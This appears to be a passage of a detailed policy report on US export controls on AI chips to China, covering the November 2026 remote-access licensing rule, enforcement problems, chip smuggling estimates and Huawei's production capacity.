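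There are two likely explanations for Nvidia's decision to stop shipping. The first is political pressure in Washington. Huang had resigned on 12 November after revelations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. The board reinstated him on 23 November. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also said its board had created a committee to oversee export compliance. The second is that the chips were already hard to deliver. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused to accept them even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Because little revenue was at stake and most deliveries were blocked, Nvidia gave up less than the number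 of approvals might suggest.

The administration kept the January policy. Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and BIS defended the approvals by pointing to the conditions in its rule. On 1 December the White House confirmed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would testify about the approvals, after the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee threatened to subpoena him, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*.

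### Fast rules and slow trade

The table counts the days between the main decisions. The last one was Nvidia's, and the date is when the company announced it.

| Decision | Date | Days since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for the H20 | 9 April 2025 | – |
| Promise of H20 licenses | 14 July 2025 | 96 |
| Announcement of H200 sales | 8 December 2025 | 147 |
| Case-by-case review for the H200 | 15 January 2026 | 38 |
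| Nvidia's halt to licensed Hopper shipments | 17 November 2026 | 306 |

The government moved from restricting the H20 to accepting applications for a much better chip in 281 days, but shipments were slow to resume. The April restriction stopped them at once because Nvidia had to obey it, and left $2.5 billion of chips unshipped in less than three weeks. After the July reversal, Nvidia sold only $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October. The $2.4 billion of sales it reported in November 2026 came more than six months after the H200 rule took effect, and were only about half of what the weaker H20 had earned in early 2025.

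The US government can stop a legal sale with only the seller's compliance, but restarting one requires a willing customer, a seller with chips to spare and, in this case, the Chinese government's approval. Because China already favored its own chipmakers, the $10.5 billion in missed H20 sales probably overstates what a faster reversal would have saved. Likewise, the 879,868 approvals do not measure how much computing power China gained.

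## Controls on chips and rented computing power in third countries

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them, by installing them in its own data center in Malaysia, for example, or by renting time on someone else's chips. BIS has required a license to supply Chinese-owned data centers abroad since 2023, but it set no explicit limit on renting until November 2026. Both controls depend on US authority over chips that come from Taiwan and may never enter the United States.

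### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR apply to goods in the United States and to US-made goods anywhere. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some foreign-made goods whose makers used US technology, so BIS can also regulate an H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Malaysia.

To apply the rule, a seller first checks how the chip was made. A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the factory made it with major equipment that is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory has some US equipment, so most advanced chips qualify. The seller then checks where the chip is going and who will receive it. If the chip meets both tests, US licensing rules apply even when the factory, seller and buyer are all foreign.

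A narrow version of this rule had existed for decades when BIS first aimed it at a single company, Huawei, in May 2020. Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year, but TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed. BIS now required foreign factories to get a license before sending Huawei any chips it had designed if they were made with US equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others, so in August 2020 BIS extended the rule to any chip made with US technology if Huawei was a party to the transaction. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Although BIS inspectors have no powers in a Taiwanese factory, BIS can cut the factory off from the US machines, parts and maintenance it needs.

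BIS has since widened the method several times. In October 2022 it wrote versions aimed at China for AI chips and supercomputers. In December 2024 it added two more, for chipmaking equipment and for certain companies on the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule then extended the AI chip version to every destination worldwide. BIS kept that extension when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Without the extension, BIS might have no authority over an H100 that goes from Taiwan to a German-owned data center in Frankfurt, and so no way to restrict who rents it.

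### Following the company instead of the chip

By October 2023 BIS had seen Chinese organizations use third countries to obtain restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS responded partly by requiring licenses for more countries. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the new total at 43, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But Chinese companies could open subsidiaries in any country BIS left out, such as Malaysia or Singapore.

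BIS therefore also based the license requirement on who owns the buyer. In 2024 Nvidia could sell H100s to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia without a license, but it needed one to supply an Alibaba subsidiary there. The rule was meant to stop companies from obtaining controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

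In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that sellers needed a license to supply the overseas units of Chinese companies. Whether this closed a gap is disputed. The 2023 rule had explicitly covered such units, so on one view the guidance added nothing, but the confusion after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule gave companies some reason to wonder whether the requirement still applied. On 4 June, China's commerce ministry was asked about the US move to close so-called "regulatory loopholes", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). If BIS did close a loophole, earlier unlicensed sales to these subsidiaries were lawful, but if it only explained an existing rule, the sellers had broken it.

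### Why renting was different

BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. When a company in Shenzhen rents H100s in Malaysia, it sends its own code and data to the chips and gets the results back, but the chips stay in Malaysia. WilmerHale notes that cloud companies in general relied on the advice, so BIS could not abandon it without creating doubt about ordinary cloud services.

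Renting also gave Chinese companies much of what they would have gained by buying. A developer that rents a thousand chips for three months can train a model and download the finished weights. The operator can end the service, but that is a small drawback for a company that cannot legally buy the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, though some of those chips probably went on to China.

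### The November 2026 license trigger

BIS dated its announcement of the remote-access rule Sunday, 15 November 2026. It filed the rule for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

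The rule approaches rentals through the hardware. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. For the H100, the calculation is:

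12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can therefore rent out 757 H100s without reaching the limit, but 758 would exceed it. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H200s or 334 B200s would also exceed the limit. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and five racks would exceed the limit.

These are small installations. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive each year without a license. Ninety-five eight-chip H100 servers draw roughly one megawatt before cooling, while BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

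A company that stayed under the limit could not keep up with the largest US developers, but it could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024. DeepSeek has said that it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. With 757 H100s, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months.

The rule counts computing power by data center, or by group of linked data centers, so whether a rental reaches the limit can depend on the operator's other Chinese customers. If ten Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s in one data center, the total would be 1,000 chips. Most law firms describe the limit as applying to this combined total, though Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it in terms of a single company. But one Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s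 from each of five unrelated operators without any operator reaching the limit.

That company would struggle to train one large model on all 3,500 chips, because its five sites must stay unconnected to be counted separately. Sites are "linked" if digital or physical connections let them share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot split a large cluster among several buildings and count each one separately. Five unconnected sites would be more useful for running finished models, since each can serve its own users.

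### Intermediaries, later changes and US data centers

The control also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that a license may be necessary when a data center's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. This stops a Chinese developer from hiring a Singapore company to rent the chips on its behalf. Read literally, the words about providing models could also cover a French developer that rents 800 H100s and sells a Chinese manufacturer access to its chatbot, even if that manufacturer is a tiny part of the developer's business.

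A data center operator can need a license long after its chips arrive. Suppose a company in Frankfurt buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 800 of them to Alibaba. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as an "in-country transfer", which requires authorization even if the company took no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

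The control does not cover chips in the United States, because no one has exported them. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it, while the operator of a data center in Malaysia would need a license to provide the same service. The US government can more easily monitor or stop the service in Texas, so the difference has some security justification. The difference also gives Chinese customers a reason to send their business to US data centers.

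### What suppliers must find out

Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS expects the supplier to find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

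A server manufacturer must therefore learn about its customer's customers, with whom it has no contract. Data centers may have promised those customers confidentiality, and some rentals go through brokers that also promise it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they need. The requirement will be hardest on small operators, which have less power to insist on new terms.

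BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in services such as online shops and video apps. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The exception lets some Chinese shopping and social media companies keep serving users abroad, but an operator could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. The operator would have to prevent this, and BIS could hardly check from outside whether it had.

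The exception may not work as written. Katten points out that the rule's introduction gives operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license, while the regulatory text exempts them.

### Ninety days for existing services

The 90-day period for data centers that already had large Chinese customers ends on 17 February 2027. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, but these do not postpone the deadline.

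The schedule is tight because BIS can take the whole period before the deadline to resolve an application or refer it to the President. An operator could therefore apply on the first day and still have no answer at the deadline. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to data centers that have applied but have no license by then.

The provision has other gaps. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define "significant volume" for existing services, although 12 million TPP is the obvious guess. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not say which prohibition these licenses would lift. An operator that received its chips lawfully in 2025 and has changed nothing since has neither exported nor transferred anything. The penalty BIS stated is possible future export restrictions, which suggests it may have doubted whether it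 could punish such an operator directly.

BIS will review applications for rentals case by case, but a Chinese company that wants to own H100s in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The difference is defensible, because an independent operator can monitor a customer and end its access. But BIS has not explained which rentals it would approve.

### Five more countries and a stricter test for chip factories

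The data-center control depends on what suppliers know about rentals. The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is simpler because it applies even to buyers with no Chinese customers. License reviewers will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can extend the requirement to other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

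When the buyer is US-owned, the exporter only has to file a monthly report on the products, quantities and parties involved, so a Malaysian cloud company must wait for a license that its US competitor in Malaysia does not need. The exemption probably reduces the work for BIS and reflects greater trust in companies it can prosecute at home, but it also favors US cloud companies over local ones. US-owned data centers are still subject to the worldwide control, so one in Malaysia needs a license if it rents too much computing power to Chinese companies.

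BIS cannot enforce these controls well without local help, and it has threatened governments that tolerate evasion. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules.

Chinese companies could also design their own AI chips and have a foreign factory make them. BIS tried to prevent this with a January 2025 rule on chip factories, which presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-center chips. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, based on an approved designer, an approved packaging company or an "authorized" designer that meets set criteria.

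The November rule removed some of these options for designers with a location or parent in the sensitive country groups or the five added countries. The designer must now generally be approved or authorized, so a factory can no longer rely on a trusted packaging company to confirm what the finished chip contains. BIS also requires a license when a factory or packaging company transfers a controlled chip for any other designer, whatever the destination. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli companies, which were not the reason for the rule but cannot qualify as authorized because of their location and need individual approval from BIS instead.

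### Were the rentals already unlawful?

BIS bases its claim about past rentals on the words "for an entity" in the 2023 control. It says the control "has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company receives or possesses the chips, and that it also applied if the company bought them indirectly or used more than half of the data center's computing power.

The old and new controls can give different results for the same data center. In these examples, one Chinese company is the only restricted customer:

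| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to the Chinese company | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | November 2026 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | License needed: 80 percent | No license: 6.3 million TPP |
| 1,000 | 800 | License needed: 80 percent | License needed: 12.7 million TPP |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | No license: 20 percent | License needed: 31.7 million TPP |

The text gives some support to BIS's reading. If "for" a company meant only delivery to that company, the word would add little. If a Malaysian operator orders 5,000 H100s because Alibaba has agreed to rent all of them, it is buying them for Alibaba in the ordinary sense of the word.

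The 50 percent threshold is much harder to defend, because the phrase contains no percentage. A seller in 2024 could not have known that it needed a license if a Chinese company used 51 percent of a data center but not if the company used 49 percent. BIS's reading is compatible with its earlier advice on renting, since the advice concerned the operator's service and the 2023 control concerned the shipment of chips. However, BIS apparently did not explain this to companies.

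Other lawyers describe the earlier rules as uncertain or permissive. Jones Day refers to a "perceived gap", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) concludes that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule, because ECRA covers exports and transfers of goods, and a foreign operator that rents out its own chips may be doing neither.

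BIS would probably have its best case against an operator that built a data center for one Chinese tenant, and a weak one where the tenant's share merely rose above half. Companies have to decide whether to disclose past rentals before anyone tests BIS's reading of the law. By disclosing voluntarily, as BIS advises, they may concede that they broke the law, but they risk a heavier penalty if they stay silent and BIS's reading prevails. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

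### Acting alone and acting with allies

The United States put the November rule into force three days after making it public, without needing the agreement of Malaysia or any other affected country. Bringing in allies takes longer, as it did for controls on chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that compete with or complement US ones, so China could have replaced some US equipment if those companies had kept selling to it.

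US officials could have tried to extend their own rules to these machines, as they had done with Huawei's chips, but that would have risked a serious dispute with two allies. They negotiated instead, and the three governments reportedly reached an understanding in January 2023.

| Equipment controls | Announced | Legal effect | Days after the first US controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | 0 |
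| Japan | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Netherlands | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

Chinese factories had about ten months to order equipment that US companies could no longer sell them freely. ASML reported that China accounted for 46 percent of its system sales in the third quarter of 2023, up from 8 percent in the first. Many of the machines it sold to China were older types that the new Dutch controls did not cover, so stockpiling explains only part of the increase.

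Cooperation was slower, but it gave the United States legal controls in the countries where chipmaking machines are made, with local officials to enforce them. The United States could not have achieved this alone in 2022. Cooperation also changed US policy. In October 2023 BIS added equipment to its own list, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq. The agency's December 2024 foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries.

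The United States has had less need to negotiate over AI chips because its own companies design the leading products. But the November rule depends on data centers in Malaysia or Singapore to identify their customers honestly, and on local authorities to help when they do not. BIS can impose this identification requirement in three days, but getting that cooperation takes longer.

### China's response

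China objected on 17 November, the day after the rule became public. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of US law against conduct in other countries. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June, the ministry had only urged the United States to correct its practices.

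Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi said the two countries should manage their differences, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's account of 3 December still describes the rule in the form BIS issued.

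## Smuggling, enforcement and the effect on Chinese AI

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and the export controls are one of the main reasons. But they have not kept banned chips out of the country. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### How officials find diverted chips

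Most known smuggling begins with an apparently legal sale to a company in a third country, which passes the chips to brokers who get them into China. Reselling them there does not break Chinese law, so US investigators focus on the point where the chips leave the legal supply chain.

BIS inspects some buyers itself. It made 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of controlled goods, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before shipment. In the rest, officials looked for goods the buyer had already received.

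BIS officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, cites a report in The Atlantic that BIS has about a dozen special agents abroad. If those agents are the officers who made the checks, they averaged about 135 each in a year.

A visit to a data center proves only that the chips were there that day. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. Its sources said that Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and that dealers then dismantled the servers and moved them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of "phantom data centers" like these, according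 to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. A US official made a similar claim about DeepSeek in February 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

Sellers also have to check their customers. One broker told reporters that Nvidia sent staff to see the equipment from a $120 million order installed because the order was so large. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as an alleged diversion. In 2026 Nvidia dropped half of the Asian companies it had pre-approved as buyers and asked customers not to rent more than half of their computing power to Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

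If BIS suspects a violation, it can detain the shipment, fine the seller, issue a denial order like the one against ZTE, or add the buyer to the Entity List. It refers the most serious cases to the Justice Department. Criminal cases are slow because prosecutors have to prove what the defendants knew and where the chips went. But investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments.

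### Can BIS enforce the rules?

BIS's penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, counting criminal cases. Much of the increase came from one case, in which BIS fined Cadence $95 million in July 2025 for selling chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. That fine made up 88 percent of BIS's civil penalties in fiscal 2025, so the total is a poor measure of how well BIS polices AI chips. Government training and outreach for exporters slowed as penalties rose, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

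BIS has fewer than 200 special agents for all its work and has requested 290 more enforcement agents in its budget submission. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including the bureau's main expert on chips. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* found that the senior career posts for both export administration and export enforcement were vacant. The Atlantic reported that three or four agents at a time had worked as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. The loss of specialists probably matters more, since the bodyguard work occupied only about 2 percent of the agents.

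A more serious allegation is that political appointees blocked cases. Unnamed sources told CBS News that 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators took some of them to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim that he interfered "completely false". The Commerce and Justice departments point to charges against 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration (dpa-AFX, *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*).

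Both accounts could be partly true. Justice brings criminal charges and Commerce controls the Entity List, so charges could continue even if Commerce stopped acting on its own evidence. The Federal Register supports the former officials on one point, since it shows that BIS added no companies to the Entity List for 410 days, between 9 October 2025 and 23 November 2026. The gap began shortly before the November 2025 trade truce with China, so trade policy may explain it as well as any reluctance to act against Nvidia's customers. The Commerce Department's inspector general began evaluating BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026.

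### The $2.5 billion server case

The Justice Department has charged several people connected with Supermicro, a California server maker, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. They include a co-founder of the company, who denies the charges. Prosecutors say the defendants sold the servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers.

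The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to the front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly claims that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. It also says the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. A former law enforcement official told CBS News that the case began as an export enforcement investigation and that bringing in the FBI was a sign the original investigators were "really stopped up".

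### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose former executive's relationship with Jensen Huang led to his brief resignation, rents out computing power. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. CBS News puts Megaspeed's purchases at up to $13 billion.

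The missing chips do not prove smuggling, because Megaspeed could have stored them or resold them lawfully. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of its sites and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Renting the other 86,000 to Chinese companies before November 2026 would not have been clearly illegal.

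The government was slow to act on Megaspeed. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. But a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

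BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. RedState reported that the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and the US Trade Representative had all supported the listing. When asked about the delay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen". BIS can add a company to the list within a day, but officials first have to agree to do so, and in this case they agreed only after the scandal around Huang. A trade expert told The Atlantic that the listing's wording might still let Megaspeed buy many types of AI chips.

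### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimates that chips totaling 660,000 "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a more powerful B200 counts as more than one. Epoch AI combined two separate estimates to get this figure.

Epoch AI based its first estimate on chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. Its list of cases, drawn from court documents and journalism, ranges from a college student with six chips to Supermicro and totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips become publicly known, although the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, lower than the 1.1 million that multiplying the list by four would give, because some allegations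 may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000, or nearly nine-tenths. The first estimate therefore depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it used a range of about 38 to 150 vendors and a much less certain range of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000 that year. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

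The table compares Epoch AI's results with those from researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and from the newsletter ChinaTalk. All are in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
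| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The other two built on the CNAS work, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. CNAS (2025) drew partly on online advertisements. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s. It warned that these data were probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips it does not have.

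Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy 128,000 H100s at $25,000 each. A sixfold gap is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that are common in trade figures. Malaysia is also only one route, so the records fit a total of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips better than one of tens of thousands.

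### Location verification

Officials and companies have looked for a way to check on chips remotely. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install on their own servers, collects information about each GPU and can estimate its location, partly from how long signals take to travel between the GPU and other computers.

The method relies on the maximum speed of signals in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets the answer 5 milliseconds later, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

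A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is not in China, as long as the software can also prove which chip replied. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also delays signals from a nearby chip. If a chip sends no reply, the owner may have smuggled it, switched it off or removed the software.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A GPU in Malaysia passes a location check even when a company in Beijing rents it, which is why BIS wrote a separate rule on remote access.

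On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Earlier that month Bloomberg had reported a narrower requirement for Southeast Asian companies that wanted official partner status.

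The software now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 2 percent of Nvidia's GPU sales in 2025 alone. It has no satellite positioning or remote off switch, and customers use it to produce evidence for BIS audits, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Nvidia has opposed off switches because hackers could exploit them, and said "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

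Without an off switch, the software cannot stop anyone from using a smuggled chip. But investigators could use it to learn quickly that a server had disappeared, rather than at the next inspection. Its effect on smuggling depends largely on whether Nvidia cuts off customers whose chips stop reporting. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, would require location verification.

### China's share of the world's computing power

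Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25 percent. The Chinese figure includes Huawei's chips but leaves out smuggled ones.

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would add about 3 percentage points to China's share, bringing it to between 8 and 9 percent. In a separate analysis based mostly on customs records, Epoch AI found that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The two estimates for China are reasonably close, given the different methods.

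China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would make up 19 percent of the country's total at the low end of Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end.

These figures also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and there could be many of them. Megaspeed's sites alone held about 86,000 GPUs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. The November 2026 rule should provide some of that information, but only for chips sold from now on and for existing services that apply for a license.

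### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. Nvidia will probably sell 5.9 million much more powerful chips. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

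For now, memory holds Huawei back even more. Epoch AI broke down its 2026 forecast by the memory each chip would use:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

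About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei cannot buy openly, and half use slower memory that makes them less suitable for generating text. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

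Others have reached similar conclusions. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any.

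All these comparisons use theoretical computing power, which probably overstates Huawei's performance because its software is less mature. But Huawei can connect 384 chips into one fast system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72, which partly makes up for Huawei's weaker chips.

### Why the gap between models is a poor test

Chinese developers have done better with models than Huawei has with chips. The gap between the best US and Chinese models depends on much more than chips, so strong models such as DeepSeek's V3 don't prove that the controls failed, though critics often treat them as proof.

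One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This lets it copy some of the results of expensive US research without paying for the computing power behind them. Google has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar allegations against Chinese companies. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Just Security, considers such "theft" part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

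DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule did not cover, so V3's success is weak evidence against the stricter 2023 rule. Likewise, if DeepSeek trained a later model on smuggled Blackwells, that model's quality would be evidence of weak enforcement, not evidence that Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia.

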